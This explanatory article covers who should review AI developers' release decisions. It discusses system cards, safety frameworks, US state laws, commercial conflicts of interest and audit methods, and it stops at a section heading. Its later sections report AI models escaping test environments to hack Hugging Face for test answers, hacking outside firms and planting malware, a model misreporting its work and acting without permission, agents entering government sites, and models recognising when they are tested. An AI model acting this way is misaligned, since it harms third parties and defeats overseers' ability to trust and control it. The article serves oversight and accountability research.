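# Who should review an AI developer's decision to release a model: industry bodies, government agencies and the control of conflicts of interest

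## What does it mean for an outsider to review a release decision?

A release decision is an AI developer's choice of whether to make a model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. The developer normally makes this choice itself, after testing the model and writing documents that explain what the model can do, what could go wrong and why release is acceptable. In a third-party review, people who do not work for the developer assess those documents or the model itself.

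*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for involving outsiders. The first is to verify what the developer says. Its example is the tobacco companies, which for about fifty years concealed their data on the harm their products did. The second is that a general-purpose model can behave in so many ways that even an honest developer is unlikely to find every serious flaw, and people with different expertise and motives will look in different places.

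### From training to release

Developers start testing a model before its training ends. They save "snapshots" of the model along the way and test several of them, often including a version without safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. The steps that follow are well documented for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic that is unusually good at breaking into software.

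According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities. Staff therefore spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend) to gain some assurance that it would not damage the company's own systems before they opened an early version to wide internal use. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Testing then showed that the model could, without human help, find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and used their results in its risk assessment. On 7 April it published the card, which runs to more than 240 pages, along with its decision not to release the model generally. It gave access only to a limited set of partners that maintain important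 software, on terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work.

Developers tend to release a model in stages, first to their own staff, then to selected partners, and then to the public through an app or a programming interface. Some then publish the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

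The stages can also overlap. Two months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) released one new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 with safeguards for general use and Claude Mythos 5 with restricted access. OpenAI planned something similar for GPT-6 Astra, with the most advanced cybersecurity functions going first to a group of testers. A single model may thus involve four or five release decisions. A reviewer who arrives shortly before the public launch has missed the first, the decision to release the model inside the company.

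### The documents

The Mythos Preview document is a system card, a technical report on one model or system that covers how the developer built and tested it, what it can do, where it fails and what safeguards surround it. This one reports tests on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack and alignment, and explains how Anthropic reached its release decision. Anthropic admitted finding oversights late in its evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. It also admitted that the model had scored so high on many objective tests that the company's conclusions relied increasingly on subjective judgement.

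The card is based on a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Crossing a threshold in such a policy does not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra announced that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and that the company was releasing it with much stronger protections. Conversely, Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview, and stated in a footnote that its policy had not required it to. A reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its framework would have missed the reasons for its most important choice about that model.

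A risk report has a wider scope than a system card. Anthropic uses the term for a periodic assessment of the overall risk from all its models, taking its safeguards into account. When a much more capable model appears between two reports, the company must publish an explanation of how the new model changes the analysis, and it usually does so in the system card. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination. A system card can also refer back to a risk report. In the card for its September 2026 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" and referred readers to its August risk report for the reason, which was greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

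The fourth kind of document, the safety case, comes from industries such as nuclear power. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case has to show how test results lead to its conclusion, whereas a system card can list the results and leave readers to draw their own. The Mythos Preview card includes a short argument of this kind. The model may be able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore runs classifiers, which are programs that screen the model's conversations in real time, and controls who may be exempt from them. It judges these and other measures to be at least as strong as its earlier protections, and so concludes that the remaining catastrophic risk is "very low but not negligible". A reviewer can then question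 specific steps, such as whether the classifiers hold up against a patient attacker and whether the earlier protections were good enough to serve as the standard.

### What the law requires

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws that make part of this paperwork a legal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than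 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon.

The developer must also publish a transparency report for each new model. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and a system card with this information is enough. The report is due before deployment or at the same time, so a company can legally publish it together with the model, leaving outsiders who rely on the report no chance to object before people are using the model. The company may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where it can. The public gets even less information about risks from internal use, because the developer sends summaries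 of those assessments to a state office and California exempts them from its public records law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's duties on frameworks and transparency reports almost word for word. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives 10 November as the registration site's opening date.

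The act requires this filing to list the developer's identity, addresses, main owners and contact persons. The filing resembles a licence, but the act does not require it to include evidence about the model's safety. The office may make rules that call for more information. The penalties are a stronger constraint. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a developer commits a violation if it fails to follow the framework it wrote for itself.

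Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In the European Union, a code of practice asks its signatories for comparable documents. On outside review, the California and New York laws require only that a large developer describe its approach to using third parties, not that it use them. Neither state makes the developer wait for anyone's approval.

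### What a reviewer examines, and with what force

The least demanding form of review is to read the developer's documents. For example, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, not the models themselves. Careful reading can turn up errors like the one Anthropic corrected in June 2026, when the card's summary gave alignment risk as "low" but the body gave it as "very low". But a reader cannot tell from a document whether the tests were good or what the developer left out.

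Outside testers can examine the model directly. They can try to get dangerous help from it, probe its safeguards and compare their findings with the developer's. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's September 2026 models, and by Anthropic's account its findings were consistent with the company's own assessment. A developer's summary of an outsider's work may not match the outsider's own report. The day after Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card, it had to correct its description of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of that group's report.

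A reviewer may also look at the company's conduct: whether staff ran the tests they were supposed to run, how the company guards the weights, and who made the decision and on what information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for audits that cover all of this. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. This access includes governance records and interviews with staff. The paper argues that risk arises from the whole organisation, not the model alone, and that a model can do harm without ever being released to the public. The late oversights in the Mythos Preview evaluations fit this argument because they were faults in the company's process. Outsiders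 know of them because the company disclosed them.

Reviewers differ in how much they may see and in what happens when they object. The weakest form of review is private advice, which the developer can ignore without anyone knowing. If the reviewer publishes its opinion, the developer can still ignore it, but customers, journalists and legislators can read it and ask questions. A reviewer has more power if the developer needs its certificate to get some benefit. For example, Brundage and colleagues propose that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules. A developer without an audit could still release its model but would lose government sales. The strongest form is a veto, which prevents release until the reviewer agrees. Aviation regulators have this power over new aircraft designs. A reviewer with more power doesn't necessarily see more. An agency could hold a veto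 but read only paperwork, while a tester with weeks of access to the model might only be able to advise the developer privately.

Three main kinds of outsider could review a release decision. A private auditor is a company or non-profit that reviews a developer under contract, usually for a fee. An industry body is an organisation that developers set up and fund to make rules for them or to review their models. A government agency acts for the state, with the powers the legislature has given it. Academics and research institutes also review models and documents, but without a contract or legal powers they depend on what the developer publishes or chooses to share.

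### GPT-2 and the review board of 2022

Developers were inviting outsiders into release decisions before any law covered the subject. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), but withheld the full version and released a much smaller one instead. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concern about malicious use, such as misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. In May the company adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing larger and larger versions, with time after each to study the effects. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August.

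Meanwhile four research institutions studied the unreleased full model. OpenAI said that it would consider their findings in its decision, but it alone decided how much weight to give them. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of the four, text from the full model received a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another of the four, found that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda, and demonstrated this for four ideologies. OpenAI reported that finding, added that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and published the full weights in November 2019. Withholding them had already lost some of its purpose, since by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated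 the model.

Three years later, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University (2022) proposed making outside advice a standing arrangement in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. (Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.) The group objected to each developer setting its release policy independently, arguing that one company's unsafe release could harm everybody and that companies working alone would each have to rediscover the same dangers.

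Liang and colleagues proposed a review board with members from universities, industry and civil society. A developer would announce which models it was willing to share, and a researcher would apply for access with a short proposal covering the purpose of the research, the kind of access needed and a plan for managing the risks. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would review the proposal, and the board would recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer it. The developer would make the final decision, but the wider community would see if it departed from the recommendation. The board's recommendations would therefore have a force somewhere between that of private advice and that of a published opinion. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that choosing the board's members would be difficult, because a board dominated by developers would not deserve public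 trust and one that excluded them might achieve little.

The proposed board appears never to have been set up. Its task would have been narrower than its name suggests. It would have reviewed researchers' plans for using a model, not a developer's case that the model was safe. The proposal expressly excluded release to customers in commercial products, the source of the developer's income.

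## How can commercial interests shape whether a model is released?

The developer that judges whether a model is safe enough to release also earns money once the model is released, which creates a conflict of interest. This conflict can influence the decision even when nobody lies. Staff have to choose how long to test, which results to report and how to interpret unclear ones, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to favor release in each choice.

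### Revenue, harm and delay

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic described its commercial incentive to release models in its prospectus, a document describing a company's business and risks for investors before it sells shares to the public. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the company wrote that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. It also called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier.

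Anthropic has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, as Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). Some of the agreements require minimum payments even if demand falls, and customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) puts the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. He also suggests that a weaker product soon affects sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards, and he attributes this mainly to a period when its models compared badly with those of OpenAI and others.

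Much of the harm a model might do would fall on people outside the company. Anthropic told investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The threat of lawsuits does not fully correct for this. Thomas expects developers to discount that threat because a catastrophe would leave them "judgment-proof", or unable to pay what a court awarded (*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, 2026).

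Suppose that a release would earn a developer $3 billion but carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. A developer worth $200 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion and the release looks profitable. Other people bear the remaining $8 billion. The release could still be worthwhile for society if users gained more than $7 billion from the model beyond what they paid for it, and delaying it would then leave society worse off. The developer's own accounts are not enough to judge this, because they leave out most of the expected damage.

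Competition adds to the pressure to release early. Thomas argues that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, so it loses customers and may lose the investors who would fund its next generation of models. He calls this a collective action problem. For example, two developers might each be able to spend another month on testing. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one waits, it loses customers to its rival. Each therefore does better by releasing, whatever the other does, and both end up with less testing than they might have preferred. They could agree to wait, but Thomas warns that competitors who coordinate may break antitrust law.

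Anthropic's conduct in September 2026 fits the argument that commercial interests can shape release decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to pace its development of frontier models. Ten days later, the company released a new version of its Opus model. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

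### How the pressure can affect a decision

The simplest way to release a model sooner is to test it for less time. This especially weakens a conclusion that the model is safe, because testers may need weeks to learn how to draw out a dangerous ability, and if they run out of time, the model appears to have passed. Thomas writes that OpenAI cut its safety testing before deployment in response to competition, but he gives no date, figures or reply from the company, so his remark is weak evidence by itself.

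OpenAI's 2026 launches show how tight a release schedule can be. The company launched GPT-6 Astra early in September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The company planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. When launches are this close together, staff who find a problem late must ask to change a date that the company has already planned around. The close dates don't prove that testing was short, since different teams can work on different models at once.

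A developer can also rewrite its own rules. In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the promise. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, the company replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which are goals that it publishes and grades itself against. The newsletter Memorandum adds that Anthropic would now pause only if it were leading the field and the risk of catastrophe were material. If every developer adopted such a rule, only the leader would ever have to pause, even if other companies found a material risk of catastrophe in their own models.

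Thomas quotes Anthropic's explanation that it saw little sense in "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that the new policy also describes some future safeguards as potentially difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry. This reasoning is coherent, because if the most cautious company stopped alone, less cautious ones would set the pace and the public might be no safer. But a company that only wanted to protect its revenue would give the same explanation, and outsiders have no good way to tell the two motives apart. Anthropic also had far more to lose from a pause than when it made the promise. It was worth around $4 billion in 2023 and about $380 billion by April 2026.

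The change shows that a developer can withdraw a safety commitment when keeping it becomes expensive, though it does not show that Anthropic had a particular model that the old rule would have stopped and the new one allowed. New York's RAISE Act may even encourage developers to withdraw or soften commitments they might fail to keep, because it penalizes them for breaking their own frameworks.

It is harder to document that a company left out an unfavourable test, since the proof would usually be in its own files. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that developers evaluate their own models and decide which failures matter and what the public should know about them. Both advocate licensed outside verifiers, and Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that works on the subject. Their main examples are incidents disclosed in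 July 2026. OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found that a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access some months before. It also found that its models had used the connection to hack three other firms, taking data from one and leaving malicious software at another. Nobody had noticed at the time, so any safety assessment Anthropic wrote in the intervening months lacked this evidence. The company later told investors that it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

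Nothing in this account suggests that Anthropic hid a result. The problem was that it did not look for incidents until after a rival's disclosure. Freedman and Hadfield somewhat overstate their case when they write that the public knows of the hacking only because the companies chose to report it. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity, so the break-in might have become public anyway. Their point holds better for the Anthropic incidents, which nobody detected when they happened.

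Finally, a developer can interpret ambiguous test results favourably. These results are becoming more common because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic told investors that this awareness creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". When a model behaves well in a test, a manager who wants to launch it can take the result at face value. A sceptic can object that the model knew it was being tested, and the data alone may not show who is right.

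Retesting can have a similar effect. If a model fails a test half the time, and staff make a trivial change and run the test again after each failure, the model has a seven in eight chance of passing within three attempts. Each step looks like ordinary engineering, and the developer can truthfully report that the model passed.

OpenAI's decision to publish the full GPT-2 model in 2019 is an early example of a developer interpreting evidence in favour of release. The decision may well have been right, but the evidence on misuse could also have supported withholding the model, and OpenAI made the decision itself even though it wanted to publish.

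### Releases that companies held back

Developers have also held models back voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called this an unusual stance for a company that was reportedly preparing to sell shares, but one that could benefit the company in the long run. Announcing that a model is too powerful to release also advertises the developer's abilities. Anthropic returned to the market two months later with Claude Fable 5.

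OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because the company had finished the model and planned to launch it within days or weeks. On 28 September 2026 it announced that it would not release the model. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, as Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra could complete more difficult tasks without human help than earlier models could, but it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

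The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The pause followed disclosures that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation.

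These decisions show that a developer's own staff can stop a launch. Some circumstances made OpenAI's decision easier, though. The company had just released three other models, so it had new products to sell. It was also under public pressure, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. Business customers would also have noticed and disliked an assistant that misreports its work or acts without permission, so caution and commercial interest partly coincided. They coincide less when a model works well for its buyers but could help someone else make a weapon. Zeff describes OpenAI's decision as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

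The argument that competition forces companies to release models has limits. Thomas writes that the competitive structure left Anthropic "no choice" when it gave up its safety commitment, but companies facing the same competition have since chosen to wait. Restraint can also bring in business. Anthropic told investors that it expects the market to reward trustworthy AI, and its reputation for safety attracts staff. But no company in the recent cases stayed behind its rivals for a long time in order to be safe, which would cost far more than cancelling one launch and would be the real test of the argument.

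Researchers and employees with direct knowledge told Mills (2026) they feared that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI would choose profits over safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates. They said that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the models can be safely released. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want training to stop.

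Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders cannot check their accounts. But people who work for a developer usually benefit from its success, so their doubts are harder to dismiss than a competitor's. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

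Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also would not remove the conflict of interest, because a model that helps a company's engineers build the next one is valuable even if no customer ever uses it. Mowshowitz thinks this kind of self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan.

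### Checks inside the company

A developer's safety teams are one of several internal checks on a launch. They test the model, write up the results and can recommend against release. They are closest to the evidence, and in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra their concerns prevailed. But their managers control their budgets, deadlines and careers, and many safety staff own shares whose value depends on the company's growth. According to the website The State of AI, Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026, told The Wall Street Journal that safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

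Management also decides how many resources these teams get. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. The figure covers only one week and leaves out salaries, so it is a rough guide to the company's priorities. But it shows that safety work shares a limited budget with research that produces the next model to sell. Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

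One level higher, a board safety committee is a small group of directors who review the results of safety work and can delay a launch if the board has given them that power. Directors who are not managers can ask harder questions than an employee can, but they depend largely on management for information and share responsibility for keeping the company in business. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and shareholders may care about safety but also watch what it costs. Before Anthropic listed its shares, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar advised investors, in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow the company's releases or limit what it earns from its best models.

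Anthropic has tried to limit the influence of commercial interests by organizing as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This duty allows the board to give up profit for safety, but it doesn't specify how much profit to give up or when a model is too dangerous to release. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggests that some investors may also value the shares less because of the company's legal form. That would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

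Anthropic's more unusual check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. If the trustees thought the board was releasing dangerous models for money, they could replace most of it.

Unlike a safety team or an ordinary board, the trustees have no personal financial motive under this arrangement. But they have less influence over any single launch, because their main power is to choose directors, and a new board cannot recall weights the company has already published. Their mission may also incline them towards release. Anthropic pursues its public purpose by building frontier models, and it told investors that its success depends on having the best ones. A trustee who owns no shares but believes the world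 is safer with Anthropic at the frontier still has a reason to want its launches to succeed.

The founders also keep considerable power. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Amodei, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

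## What does an outside reviewer do, and what can it find?

An outside reviewer starts out knowing only what the developer has published, which is less than the developer's own directors know. What it can find after that depends mostly on what the developer agrees to show it and for how long.

### The steps of a review

The reviewer and the developer first agree on which models, risks and period the review will cover. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it covered only AI agents that the companies used internally, over one month. Other METR reviews cover a single chapter of one Anthropic report, and a favourable review of a chapter on misaligned behaviour is not evidence about the risk from biological weapons.

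Someone also has to request the review. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so. He thought the trustees should at least request one next time. METR did review parts of the company's report, under its own arrangements with Anthropic.

The two sides then settle what the reviewer may see. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish three levels of access to a model in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. With black-box access, a reviewer can send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of what happens inside the model. White-box access extends to the weights, the architecture, the training data and the development documents.

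In practice, a reviewer often combines shallow access to the model with information from the developer. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR could use the model through a programming interface for ten business days and see the model's written reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one member of staff. METR ran a few tests itself but based its assessment mainly on Anthropic's information and on what it already knew about earlier models.

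The reviewer next reads the developer's documents, then questions its staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks the questions matter more. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. An engineer can explain why the team dropped a test or which result worried it, and a reviewer with only the files might not know to look for either.

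The reviewer may then repeat some of the developer's tests or add its own, and it writes up its findings. The developer normally sees a draft so that it can correct mistakes and protect secrets. Brundage and colleagues recommend a structured process that lets companies correct factual errors but prevents them from influencing the conclusions. The arrangement for Mythos 5.1 was looser. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card.

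No outside authority settles a disagreement between the reviewer and the developer. The reviewer can try to persuade the developer to change its document, or publish its objection if the contract allows. When Anthropic has revised a report during a review, METR has published two reviews, one of the original text and one of the revision. Readers can then see what the reviewer objected to even after the developer has fixed it.

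### Checking the developer's tests and running new ones

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are AI developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions an outsider can serve: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking how the developer did its own assessment and whether the results support its conclusions. The most direct way is to run the same tests again. Reviewers rarely repeat them all, and concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, such as a report that a model falls just short of being able to do AI research alone. Repeating a test can expose errors in the original code, biased scoring or a result that changes with slight rewording of the prompt. But the reviewer needs nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which can be hard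 to get.

Even then the numbers will differ, because a model doesn't give the same answer every time. Suppose a framework sets a threshold at a 25% success rate, and the developer reports 8 successes in 40 attempts, or 20%. The reviewer repeats the test and gets 11 successes, or 27.5%. With so few attempts, chance alone can easily produce that gap. The reviewer has found that 40 attempts are too few to show that the model is below the threshold, not that the developer made a mistake.

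A reviewer can also examine the design of a test without running it. A biology exam may measure general knowledge of microbes but be weak evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. A hacking exercise may reward puzzle-solving more than the skills a real attacker needs. Some tests are too easy to show when a model becomes dangerous, or so hard that they miss risks already present. This kind of review is most useful while the developer can still change the design, but it cannot detect errors in how staff later run the test.

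The broadest kind of confirmation follows the whole argument from the evidence to the decision. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) suits this kind of review because its chapter on misalignment breaks the case into eight numbered claims. The third claim is that severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is very unlikely. It rests on four narrower claims, one of which is based on experience with Anthropic's earlier models. A reviewer can ask how far earlier models are a guide to a more capable one, and how well the third claim is supported if they are not. The Frontier Model Forum lists mistakes to look for in such arguments, including treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety and assuming that attackers will not try simple tricks. It also points out that documents describe safeguards as designed, which may differ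 from the safeguards actually running.

Robustness work uses different methods from the developer's so that it can find what the developer's tests missed. If the developer's prompts fail to draw out a dangerous ability, a reviewer who uses the same prompts will miss it too. The Forum describes two approaches. In open-ended assessment, outsiders choose their own tasks and measures, sometimes on a version of the model with little safety training. In adversarial testing, they try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would, so they need a model with safeguards like those planned for release. Neither approach can rule out a successful attack, and the most dangerous attacks may appear only after release, when many more people are trying.

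In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report in August, and in October it and Anthropic each published further analysis. A reviewer who only read a system card could not have found this. But the test itself had effects outside the laboratory, and the institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

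In supplementation, the Forum's third function, outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that the company's engineers could not. This can improve the assessment, but the specialist is then helping to produce the developer's evidence, and someone else still has to judge it. Readers who see an outside group's name in a system card should therefore check which function it served.

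The Forum and Brundage and colleagues disagree about who should control outside assessments. The Forum expects developers to choose the timing and depth, and wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria and to see even training processes and the allocation of computing power when the audit requires it. The Forum's approach protects trade secrets and costs its members less. But a developer that decides what assessors need can leave out information that would have changed their conclusions, even if it acts in good faith.

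### Checking whether the developer followed its framework

A compliance review checks whether a developer kept the commitments in its safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, proposes that an independent outsider do this. According to the paper, such reviews are likely to increase compliance and give people inside and outside the company more assurance. They are also likely to cost money, create security risks and sometimes damage a company's reputation, though the paper suggests that practices from other industries can reduce these problems. New York's penalties for breaking a framework give developers another reason to want a review.

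The paper works through six choices:

- who conducts the review
- what information the reviewer can use
- how it assesses compliance
- what it discloses to outsiders
- how its findings affect development and deployment
- when the review happens

For each of them the paper suggests a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" approach.

Reviews can differ greatly in depth and timing. Anthropic, for example, must publish an explanation when a much more capable model appears between two risk reports. A lawyer with the published documents could check in a day whether the explanation exists and whether it appeared on time. To judge whether it was any good, a reviewer would need internal test results, records of the decision, interviews with the people who made it, and a team member who knows how to test models. A review finished before launch could still affect the release, while an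 annual review could only improve the next one.

The weakness of any compliance review is that it doesn't evaluate the framework itself. Anthropic's August risk report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous report. A compliance reviewer would apply the new threshold without judging whether Anthropic should have changed it, which may be the more important question for the public.

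### What a reviewer can honestly conclude

A reviewer who spent a week with a model and one who spent months inside the company can both report that they found no serious problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to distinguish such reviews. The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the model is.

At AAL-1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They could honestly conclude that the system showed no dangerous ability in the tests described, provided the company's account of it is accurate. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and get a more complete view of risk across the organisation. They could then also say whether the company's practices matched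 its claims in the areas they examined. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

Auditors at AAL-3 would take still fewer of the company's claims on trust and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. Their conclusion could cover the company as a whole, but only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out deception serious enough to matter. That would be very hard, because a reviewer who uses a model over the internet normally cannot prove that it is the same model the developer will release, or that the developer has handed over every relevant record. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and call for research and trial audits to make them so.

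The paper recommends that each audit state the assumptions behind its findings, and that the findings lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September, so an audit of the first could have been out of date within three months.

### METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report

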